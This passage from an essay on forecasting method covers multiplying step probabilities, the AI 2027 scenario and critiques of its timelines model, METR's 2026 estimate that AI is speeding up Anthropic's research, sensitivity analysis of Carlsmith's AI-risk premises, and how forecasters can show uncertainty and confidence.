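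Carlsmith replied that a fully good outcome depends on too much else, including how people use AI that works as intended and whether some other disaster happens first. Lifland accepted that this would make the project harder but still wanted to know which situations would be stable enough to avoid an obvious catastrophe. That seems a reasonable compromise, because a forecaster can ask what safety requires without also having to predict a fully good outcome.

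### When to split a forecast

Multiplying the probabilities of a forecast's steps is sometimes the right method. Yudkowsky, who claimed never to have reasoned this way, went too far in advising others not to. Carlsmith, replying to Soares, gave the example of a prediction that next New Year's Day you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. That prediction requires several unrelated events, so anyone judging it should multiply their probabilities. Leaving a claim in one piece is also risky, because a short statement can hide how much it requires.

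The programmer Jeff Kaufman also defended the method. He had used it to estimate the chance that cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them, would work. He multiplied the chances of getting past a long list of obstacles, and Yudkowsky called the resulting estimate "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman points out that each probability did assume success at the earlier steps. For example, he thought it unlikely that running a revived mind on a computer would cost too much, because a world that had got that far would probably have very cheap computers.

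Kaufman admits that an early version had so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure. People often give a single catch-all category too little probability, but if they add one to every stage, they can easily give them too much in total. Kaufman later removed most of that probability and dropped the steps that were almost certain to succeed. Dropping them is sensible because even slightly low estimates add up. Ten steps that nobody seriously doubts, at a cautious 99% each, reduce the overall chance of success by almost 10%.

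Kaufman also observes that businesses routinely multiply the probabilities of successive steps, with good results. Suppose 20% of the visitors to a shop's website look at a product, 10% of those put it in their basket, and half of those pay. The shop can expect 100 sales from 10,000 visitors. This works because the shop has watched thousands of people at each step and counts only those who reached it, so each percentage is already conditional on the earlier steps. A forecaster of transformative technology has no such counts and has to imagine a world in which several surprising things have already happened.

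A forecaster can label a probability "given the steps above" without picturing a world in which those steps have happened. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog estimated a 2.6% chance that AI would kill or disempower everyone by multiplying the probabilities of five stages, explicitly assuming at each stage that the earlier safeguards had failed. Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that the blogger had still treated each stage as a fresh question with a moderate answer. Harms's counterexample splits humanity's survival alongside superintelligent AI into a hundred single years. Nobody knows much about 2093, so 99% seems a fair guess for surviving it, but a hundred such guesses imply a 63% chance of extinction. A world that had already lived safely with superintelligence for 67 years would probably face much less than a 1% risk in 2093.

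The method lowers the probability of whichever outcome the forecaster divides into requirements, so it can make disaster look likely, as in Harms's example, as well as unlikely. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that dividing an outcome into alternative routes has the opposite effect. Someone who lists ten independent routes to an event and gives each a 10% chance implies a 65% chance that it happens. Tetlock's experts made a similar error with their many small scenarios for Canada.

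Splitting a forecast into steps therefore helps most when each step has its own evidence. In the fusion forecast, engineers can judge the reactors and bankers can judge the loans better than either group could judge the whole chain. Splitting does more harm than good when one person guesses at every step from the same general feeling about the technology, because the answer then depends mainly on how many steps that person chose to write down.

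A forecaster who does split should first look for causes that affect several steps. Carlsmith suggests making such a cause a separate premise. Silver could have asked whether Trump was an unusually effective campaigner, estimated the later stages once for yes and once for no, and averaged the results. The forecaster should also check whether each step is necessary and add the probability of any route that avoids it. In the fusion example, a state-run programme could reach 1% of the world's electricity without bank loans. If the five-step private route has a 44% chance, and a state programme has a 10% chance of succeeding if the private route fails, the total is 44% + 0.56 × 10%, or about 50%.

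It also helps to write down a direct estimate of the final outcome before multiplying the probabilities of the steps. When the two numbers differ by a factor of five, as the superforecasters' did, averaging them would hide the problem. The forecaster can instead reconsider each step's probability, assuming that all the earlier steps really happened. If the later probabilities still seem right, the forecaster should revise the direct estimate.

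## AI 2027: a story published with probability models

*AI 2027* tells a story and gives its probabilities in supplements, whereas Carlsmith published a chain of probabilities without narrating the events. The team behind *AI 2027* dated its claims, published its code and has kept revising its forecasts in public, so readers can compare both the story and the probabilities with what happened.

### The scenario and its supplements

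*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicts that the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade will exceed that of the Industrial Revolution, and describes one way this could happen. In mid-2025, companies advertise AI agents that can order a burrito, but the agents often get it wrong. By the end of that year, a fictional company called OpenBrain is building the largest data centres in the world, and its rivals are three to nine months behind. Its model Agent-1 takes 4 × 10²⁷ calculations to train, 200 times as many as GPT-4. During 2027, AI takes over all of the company's coding and then improves until it is superintelligent, or far better than people at almost everything.

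The story has two endings. In the "race" ending, the company presses on and AI eventually kills everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, people keep control. The authors wrote the race ending first, then added the other to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. They recommend neither and say their goal is "predictive accuracy". Five research supplements cover questions such as when AI will automate coding, how quickly superintelligence will follow and what goals AI systems will have.

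Forecasts of AI are often vague. *AI 2027* tells a story partly because its authors wanted their forecast to be as specific and numerical as possible, even though that meant describing only one of many futures. Lifland, one of the authors, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that many people talked about an AI takeover without "gaming out what that would actually look like".

The authors also wanted the events to fit together. They wrote the first period, then the next, through to the end, then threw the draft away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They found that working through the whole sequence revealed questions and connections they had missed, and sometimes changed how likely they thought something was.

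The third reason was that specific claims can be graded later. In a shorter scenario written in August 2021, Kokotajlo had correctly predicted export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. *AI 2027* cites that scenario as a surprising success but says it got many things wrong.

### The date in the title

The authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for superhuman AI to arrive, but their medians were somewhat later than the title suggests. They added a note saying so to the front page on 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication. Almost a million people had visited the site in its first weeks, so many readers saw the title without the note.

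The way people write scenarios can push the date earlier still. Suppose a technology has three stages left, and each independently has a 50% chance of taking one year, a 30% chance of taking two and a 20% chance of taking four. A writer who always asks what will most likely happen next gives each stage one year, so the technology arrives after three. That outcome has only a 12.5% chance. The most likely total is four years, and the median is six. *AI 2027* was written one period at a time, so its story may run early, even compared with its authors' own most likely date.

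### A curve that reaches infinity

The timelines supplement predicted when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. Its simpler method relied on a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds an AI's "time horizon", the task length at which the AI succeeds a given share of the time. The supplement used an 80% success rate, which put the best AI's horizon at 15 minutes in early 2025.

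Each forecaster estimated how long the horizon would be when a superhuman coder arrived. Lifland's estimate was ten years, while Nikola Jurkovic, the other main forecaster, chose a month and a half. The model then ran a simulation that drew most of its other inputs from lognormal distributions. The logarithm of a lognormally distributed quantity follows a bell curve, so the quantity is always positive and can occasionally be very large. One input, the horizon's current doubling time, had a median of 4.5 months, with the middle 80% of the distribution between 2.5 and 9 months.

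In about 45% of the runs, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. In another 45% or so, the doubling time stayed constant, and in the rest it grew. The model then sped up progress to account for AI's help with AI research.

The supplement described the accelerating curve only in words. In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, published a long critique of the model that turned the description into an equation. If the first doubling takes T₀ months and each later one takes a fraction α less than the last, then n doublings take

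t = T₀ + T₀(1 − α) + … + T₀(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ = T₀ × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) / α

Rearranging gives (1 − α)ⁿ = 1 − αt/T₀. Taking logarithms then gives the number of doublings by month t:

n = ln(1 − αt/T₀) / ln(1 − α)

Each doubling multiplies the starting horizon, H₀, by two, so after t months the horizon is H₀ × 2ⁿ, which is the same as

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

With T₀ at 4.5 months and α at 0.1, the exponent is about −6.6 and the bracket is 1 − t/45. After 45 months the bracket is zero, and zero raised to a negative power is infinite. This happens because the doubling time at month t is T₀ − αt, which shrinks by a tenth of a month every month and so falls from 4.5 months to zero after 45 months.

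The table compares this curve with steady doubling, leaving out any help from AI. It starts in April 2025 and counts a working year as 2,000 hours.

| Date | Doubling every 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| May 2026 | 1.9 hours | 2.4 hours |
| April 2027 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| April 2028 | 64 hours | 5 working years |
| October 2028 | 161 hours | 6,800 working years |
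| January 2029 | 256 hours | infinite |

The two curves are close together for the first year, so it is hard to tell from early data which is more accurate. The best AI's measured horizon in May 2026 was 3.1 hours, above both curves.

### What titotal objected to

The curve reaches infinity at time T₀/α, which doesn't depend on the starting horizon, H₀. If the starting horizon is cut from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, a factor of 60 billion, the curve still becomes infinite after 45 months, and it passes ten working years only about eight months later. titotal thought this strange behaviour needed a strong justification, and did not find one in the supplement.

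The supplement also fixed α at 10% in every accelerating run, although it is one of the most influential numbers in the model. With T₀ at 4.5 months, the time horizon reaches infinity in October 2027 if α is 15% and in October 2032 if α is 5%. The published distribution looked wide because the other inputs varied, but it left out this five-year difference. The starting horizon was fixed too, despite the error bars on METR's measurements.

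titotal fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points to show how little the data constrained the forecast. Both curves fit the data about equally well, but by 2030 one had reached infinity and the other only a few months.

Another objection came from running the model backwards. On Lifland's estimates, AI sped up research by a factor of about 1.1 at the model's start and a median of 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrived. Run backwards from the start, the factor fell below 1, implying that AI had slowed research down before anyone used it. The forecasters traced this to a bug. For the halfway point between 1.1 and 8.5, the code used their geometric mean, √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06. Lifland had meant to apply that calculation only to the part above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87.

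titotal was also critical of the method the authors preferred, which began with the date when AI would match the best human score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The supplement showed a curve fitted to past scores, which put that date between early 2026 and early 2027. The code did not use the curve. Each forecaster had typed in a range instead, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. Lifland replied that the curve had "informed" the estimates.

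The authors had also widely shared a graph that appeared to show new AI models landing on the forecast's curve, but no run of the forecasting model had produced that curve. Lifland later compared the curve with runs in which the superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, as in the story, and agreed that it was not representative.

### The authors' reply

The authors paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each under an advertised bounty for finding mistakes. Fixing the mistakes titotal found delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by about nine months. All the corrections together, including Johnson's and a few of the authors' own, moved the median in the simpler method, using Lifland's inputs, from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of arrival by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

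They mostly defended the accelerating curve and said they should have given it more weight. METR measures tasks by how long they take people, so an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has, by definition, an infinite horizon. If such an AI is possible with finite computing power and research, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any steady doubling. They also argued that long tasks draw repeatedly on the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so extending the horizon from 1,000 to 2,000 years might take less progress than extending it from one minute to two.

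titotal had asked what could cause such sudden jumps. On the median curve, an AI that can do tasks of 1,000 working years can do tasks of 10,000 working years five weeks later, which is hardly long enough to train a new model. The authors' argument supports some acceleration eventually. It doesn't say when the acceleration begins, and it gives no reason to prefer 10% to 5%.

Their answer on the starting point was better. They said the doubling time should depend on how capable AI is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. A curve that starts at 15 nanoseconds would then take 16 years to double the first time and about 163 years to reach infinity.

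titotal and the authors also had a more basic disagreement about whether to publish such forecasts at all. titotal thought that precise forecasts from weak models make people overconfident, and recommended making plans that would work however AI turns out. The authors replied that people have to act on some view of the future, and that a flawed model plus intuition is better than intuition alone. For example, someone deciding whether to spend three years at law school has to assume something about AI timelines, even if they refuse to put a number on them.

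### How the story compared with events

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, graded its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that the measurable quantities were moving at about 65% of the pace in the story. Most of the descriptive predictions, such as coding agents that work more like employees, were on schedule.

| Measure | In the scenario | What happened |
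|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading AI company's annual revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading AI company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 (OpenAI) |

The total depends on how the graders combine the measures. Averaging by category gave between 58% and 66%, while averaging the individual predictions gave 75%. The median prediction scored 84%. The score for METR's time horizon depends on what counts as the forecast. The horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 model that matched the story's dates, but at 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken graph.

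The gap was much wider for how much AI speeds up AI research, which drives the scenario's plot. By the authors' own estimate, this was only about 17% of what they had predicted, mainly because they now thought AI had been less useful at the start of 2025 than they had assumed. A critic complained that the 65% figure mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centres, and so hid the slow progress on real-world usefulness. Kokotajlo replied that the leading companies' revenue had since risen above the scenario's prediction, which is some evidence that customers find AI useful.

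At 65% of the story's pace, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so their adjusted dates were mid-2028 to mid-2030. By July 2026, with more data, their preliminary estimate of the pace had risen to about 75%. At that pace, without the adjustment for slower growth, the rise would start around August 2027 and end in late 2028.

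### A year of changing forecasts

By then the AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, had replaced the original model. It tracks "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, and simulates how automation feeds back into research. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, reached when a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

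*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that METR (2026) had expanded its task set from 170 tasks to 228, and the new version showed faster growth. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut his median for the horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

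No measurement can yet settle how long that horizon has to be. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledged that perhaps no finite horizon would be enough, and that disagreement about how sharply the trend will accelerate leads to very different dates. Horizons also vary with the kind of task. Compared with METR's tasks, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks whose results are easy to check, and two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random inside AI companies. The post reports an earlier expectation of a factor of about four for the easily checked tasks.

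Lifland and colleagues therefore began to rely more on "uplift", meaning how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, and they extrapolated the amount above 1. For example, if uplift is 1.5 and the extra 0.5 doubles every six months, uplift reaches 2 after six months, 3 after a year and 5 after 18 months. They also tried extrapolating revenue. The dates they forecast in August were only slightly earlier than before, but they felt somewhat more confident in them.

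The time-horizon trend has continued. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put METR's latest doubling time at about 3.6 months in November, using a 50% success rate. By then, the doubling time would have fallen to about 2.6 months on the accelerating curve of April 2025, or stayed at 4.5 months under steady doubling.

### The November update

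On 5 November 2026, METR published a study of Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. METR's staff had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

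Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their own model, Kokotajlo's, had put the probability of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026 at under 4%. The story in *AI 2027* doesn't reach that speed-up until about five months later, in spring 2027.

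All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. At that point, a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given this only a 50% chance before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. If companies or governments do, the outcome won't fully show whether the forecasts were right.

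The update lists several methods for dating the superhuman researcher.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
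| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods extend the same company's data from the past year or so. The last date also moves later if the runs must match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026 as well as the November figure, because AI's contribution then grows more slowly than in most runs that match only the November figure.

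The update's title, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, could mislead readers in the same way as the original. An intelligence explosion is AI improving AI faster and faster until it is superintelligent. The authors give roughly even odds that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

### How firm the 1.7 is

METR's estimate rests mainly on an index that combines Anthropic's scores on many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure of 1.7 can be reproduced by attributing 80% of the increase in pace to AI. The increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI accounts for a rise to 1.72 times the old pace.

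Both inputs are quite uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate of 1.9 varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. METR thinks AI caused most of the acceleration but calls the 80% a guess. The table shows the speed-up due to AI if its share of the acceleration is 80% or 50%.

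| Overall pace compared with before | If AI's share is 50% | If AI's share is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest result from other analyses) | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| 1.4 (all companies' models) | 1.20 | 1.32 |
| 1.9 (METR's main estimate) | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 2.9 (highest result from other analyses) | 1.95 | 2.52 |

The data might also show a single jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that it fits quite well with a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, agrees that Anthropic's public models alone could be consistent with one jump and no lasting acceleration, but argues that its unreleased models rule this out.

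New training methods can also speed up progress without AI doing more of the research. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. It attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

The *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had not seen the full report, notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the redactions included METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration.

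Anthropic's estimates were similar. In August it had said publicly that AI was speeding up its progress, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just under two. This is a useful check on METR's judgement, but METR and Anthropic used much of the same data.

Even 1.7 would be a large effect, because AI can speed up only some of the work that goes into a better model. Cotra starts from an overall doubling, which would require algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast, since part of progress comes from more computing power for training. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If progress on algorithms depends on the square root of each, and the growth in computing power is unchanged, researchers would have to do four to nine times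 as much work. Cotra raises this to about ten because the easier discoveries run out sooner. Anthropic staff informally report about 12.

Judging by the evidence METR could publish, AI was probably speeding up Anthropic's progress noticeably by the autumn of 2026. The difference between 1.3 and 1.7 depends largely on evidence that outsiders cannot see.

### What one miss can show

The AI Futures Model makes predictions about many quantities. If someone checked 25 unrelated ones, there would be a 64% chance of finding at least one result that the model had given a chance of 4% or less. But the speed-up from AI is central to the model, which uses it to work out how quickly everything else will happen.

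Suppose for now that the 1.7 is right. Someone who had been 80% confident in the model, and who knew of a rival model that gave this result a 30% chance, should now be only about 35% confident:

(0.8 × 0.04) / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.35

So one missed forecast can count heavily against a model if there is a good alternative, but it can't show which part of the model failed. Lifland and colleagues tried changing both the inputs and the structure, and reached no strong conclusion about what had gone wrong.

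If the 1.7 is uncertain, a forecaster who trusted the model should also have doubted METR. Suppose METR would publish a finding like this 60% of the time if the speed-up really were at least 1.7, and 10% of the time if it were smaller. Starting from 4%, the forecaster should then give a speed-up of at least 1.7 a probability of only 20%:

(0.04 × 0.6) / (0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 0.20

The new forecasts went much further and were built around 1.7. That makes sense if the forecasters considered METR's evidence very strong, or if they had never fully believed the model's 4%.

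Other forecasters were less surprised, or thought they should have been less surprised. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating*, Mowshowitz notes that six weeks earlier Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI forecaster, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. In a later essay, *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Mowshowitz puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the baseline, and says forecasters should have made much of this update months before.

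Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that the November update combines, that full automation of AI research is closer and that progress will then keep accelerating. Davidson thinks automation is probably closer, because AI is better at research than Davidson had realised and is improving faster. The study is also evidence against the view of some economists that a shortage of computing power would cancel out any gain from faster researchers, but the shortage could still slow progress later. Davidson made only a moderate update towards an intelligence explosion, and is less confident of one than Lifland and colleagues seem to be.

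On this one quantity, the 2025 story has so far done better than the 2026 model. The story was about five months too slow, while the model, with 16 months more data, gave the result almost no probability. This doesn't show that stories forecast better, because nine months earlier its authors had graded a closely related part of the same story as far behind schedule.

### Did the models produce the beliefs?

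A million people read AI 2027, a gripping story that seemed to have serious modelling behind it, and some later felt misled about how the story and the models were connected. One complaint was that the authors had adjusted the inputs until the models' results matched their intuitions. A more sympathetic view was that nobody could derive such a forecast from a trend line, and that the models were only a check on whether the authors' expectations were consistent with reasonable assumptions.

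There is good evidence that judgement sometimes came before modelling. Lifland's and Jurkovic's requirements for a superhuman coder differed by a factor of 80, and neither came from data. Lifland has said that he tried not to tune the inputs to fit his existing beliefs, but probably did so to some extent. In 2026, Kokotajlo changed his estimate from three years to one based on his impression of a single AI model. In November, the authors changed their minds mainly because of METR's report, then discarded the model runs that were inconsistent with the report.

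The models also changed the authors' forecasts. Kokotajlo moved his median back to 2028 before publication, in large part because of the first timelines model, and Lifland's dates moved earlier and then later as he worked on that model. The authors first replied to titotal's critique that it would not significantly move their overall median, and later added that it might.

The code also allowed outsiders to find the mistakes. titotal could see that α was the same in every run and work out the consequences. Readers could not have learned from the story alone that its date depended on α.

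## How forecasters can show the weak links in their reasoning

Unlike *AI 2027*, most forecasts are published without code, so readers rely on the forecaster to point out where the argument is most likely to fail. This takes analysis as well as honesty, because forecasters can be wrong about which of their assumptions matter.

### Finding the step that matters most

The weak link in an argument is the step whose uncertainty most affects the conclusion. Suppose four steps of the five-step fusion story each have an 80% chance, given the steps before them. If the forecaster is sure that the fifth step's chance is between 75% and 85%, the chance of the whole story is between 31% and 35%. If the fifth step's chance could be anywhere from 30% to 95%, the chance of the whole story could be anywhere from 12% to 39%. A forecaster might write "80%" for the fifth step in both cases, and a reader who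 saw only that number would not know how uncertain the step was.

The least probable step in a forecast may not be the weak link in its reasoning. If regulators awarded the last permit by lottery and one applicant in five won, that step would cut the total probability to 8%, but nobody would need to investigate it because its odds would already be known.

In a sensitivity analysis, a forecaster changes one input at a time across its plausible range, holds the others fixed and records how far the answer moves. Carlsmith's six premises about AI are a good example because other people have assigned their own probabilities to them. The table starts from Carlsmith's overall estimate of 5.1% and replaces the probability of one premise at a time with the lowest and highest figures given by Carlsmith, the superforecasters, Lifland and Soares.

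| Premise | Carlsmith's figure | Lowest and highest figures | Carlsmith's total becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible and affordable | 65% | 65–85% | 5.1–6.7% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 80–100% | 5.1–6.4% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder | 40% | 40–90% | 5.1–11.6% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25–95% | 2.0–7.5% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 5–95% | 0.6–12.2% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40–100% | 2.2–5.4% |

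The final estimate varies by a factor of 19 depending on the probability given to the fifth premise. Carlsmith gave the first and fourth premises the same 65%, but the fourth affects the estimate much more because people disagree about it more. Someone with a week to improve this forecast should probably spend it on the fifth premise, which concerns whether people could contain an AI failure that had already done great damage.

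Changing one input at a time can miss a great deal if the inputs are related. Raising the third and fifth premises to their highest figures together takes the total to 27%, more than twice the total from raising either one alone. The method also reveals nothing about an input the forecaster never varies, such as the fixed 10% acceleration in *AI 2027*.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Sensitivity analysis takes the structure of the argument for granted. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert's calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. To get the probability of the event, X, a forecaster has to include the case where the argument fails:

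P(X) = P(X given sound) × P(sound) + P(X given unsound) × P(unsound)

Suppose an argument gives a disaster a 1% chance and is 90% likely to be sound. If it is unsound, the forecaster would put the chance at 20%. The answer is then

0.01 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.029

The result is 2.9%, almost three times the argument's estimate, and more than two-thirds of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

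The correction can be enormous when the original probability is tiny. Ord and colleagues imagine a solid-looking report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that the report is flawed, and one in a thousand that the catastrophe happens if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) discusses a real case in which a physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, below 10⁻⁴⁰. The disaster may well be impossible, but nobody's reasoning is reliable enough to justify a probability that low.

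Putting the chance of a flaw in an argument at one in a thousand is generous to the argument. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in leading journals do, and many flawed papers don't need to be retracted. In hospitals, where mistakes can be fatal, about 1–2% of drug administrations involve the wrong dose. These rates come from other kinds of work, but an argument about AI in 2060 is unlikely to be more reliable than hospital dosing.

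Ord and colleagues separate an argument's theory, model and calculations to estimate the chance that it is flawed. In *AI 2027*, the theory was that the length of tasks AI can complete is a good guide to AI progress. In the model, each doubling of that length took 10% less time than the last. The calculations contained the averaging bug, which has since been fixed. If a forecaster gives the theory a 95% chance of being adequate, the model a 90% chance of being adequate if the theory is, and the calculations a 98% chance of being correct, the argument has an 84% chance of being sound.

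The chance of X if the argument fails is often even harder to estimate. If the forecaster in the first example had no idea what it was, the overall chance of X could be anything from 0.9% to 10.9%. One way to estimate the chance of X if the argument fails is to ask what someone who had never heard the argument would infer from past cases.

Ord and colleagues argue that when an argument puts a probability near zero, doubts about the argument are more likely to raise the probability than lower it, because nearly any alternative is higher. When an argument gives 95%, the correction is usually downward. When it gives 40%, the correction is often too small to be worth making. For example, a forecaster whose argument gives 40%, who is 90% confident in that argument and would otherwise say 20%, ends up at 38%.

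A second argument helps if it would fail for different reasons. Suppose another argument also puts the chance of the disaster at 1% and is 90% likely to be sound, and that either argument is enough if it holds. If their flaws are independent, there is a 1% chance that both fail, and the estimate drops from 2.9% to 1.2%. If the second has a 50% chance of failing when the first does, the estimate is about 2%. Two papers that extend the same trend line therefore give much less support than two independent arguments.

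### Likelihood and confidence

Two people can both give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads but have very different amounts of evidence for it. One has tested their coin thousands of times. The other has a bent coin and no idea which side it favours. If each coin then lands heads once, the first person still says 50% for the next toss, while the second, using Laplace's rule, says 67%.

ODNI's *ICD 203*, a directive from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, requires analysts to state both how likely an event is and how confident they are in the basis for that judgement. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, makes a similar distinction. Its *AR5 Uncertainty Guidance Note* bases confidence on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, and on how far experts agree.

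Some probability words mean different things in different reports. "Likely" means 55–80% in US intelligence reports and at least 66% in IPCC reports. Forecasters can avoid this ambiguity by giving the percentage.

According to a study from the National Intelligence University, the directive never defined levels of confidence, so agencies have been inconsistent about what they base the levels on and how they distinguish them from likelihood. Readers can easily mistake a phrase such as "we have moderate confidence that an attack is unlikely" for a single judgement. ODNI tells analysts not to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

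Experts have trouble with the distinction too. *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) surveyed scientists who had written for the IPCC and found that they gave wider probability ranges for the same likelihood term when it came with "medium confidence" than with "high confidence". Widening the range is a sensible reaction to weak evidence, but it counts the weakness twice if the writer has already allowed for it. Forecasters can prevent this by telling readers whether their range includes doubts about the evidence.

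*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes that forecasters report two numbers. Suppose a die has a star on one side, no star on two sides, and three sides that nobody has seen. The "belief" that a star will come up is 1/6, which counts only the side known to have a star. The "plausibility" is 4/6, which also counts the three unseen sides. The gap between the two shows how much is unknown, and CSET argues that this kind of ignorance dominates AI risk. Anyone who has to bet on the die still needs a single number, perhaps 42% if each unseen side is equally likely to have a star or not. But the gap is a reason to try to look at the unseen sides before betting.

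### Writing a forecast that others can check

In *Reasoning Transparency* (2017), written for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser advises writers to make their analysis easy to evaluate by opening with a summary that links to the supporting sections, showing which considerations matter most, and stating how confident they are in each major claim and what supports it. Muehlhauser complains that many scientific papers hardly indicate how confident their authors are in different claims, and that some cite whole books without page numbers.

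"Support" can mean a careful reading of the research, a quick look at some abstracts, a conversation with an expert or a hunch. All of these are acceptable if the reader knows which it was. In the fusion forecast, "banks will lend because governments guarantee the sales" might become:

> Banks will probably lend (80%). I base this on conversations with two lenders. I have not checked how banks treated similar guarantees for nuclear plants, and a bad record there could lower my estimate to 40%.

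The longer version is duller, but a reader who knows about nuclear finance can now correct the forecast.

Forecasters should also report a model's output separately from their overall judgement. The simulation of fusion's growth gave a 19% chance of reaching 1% of the world's electricity by the end of 2055, while the forecaster's table gave 40%. The forecaster should explain the gap. They may expect a state programme to build several plants at once, which the simulation leaves out. If so, that expectation accounts for about half of the 40% and needs its own evidence. Publishing only the 40%, with the simulation attached, would suggest to readers that the simulation had produced it.

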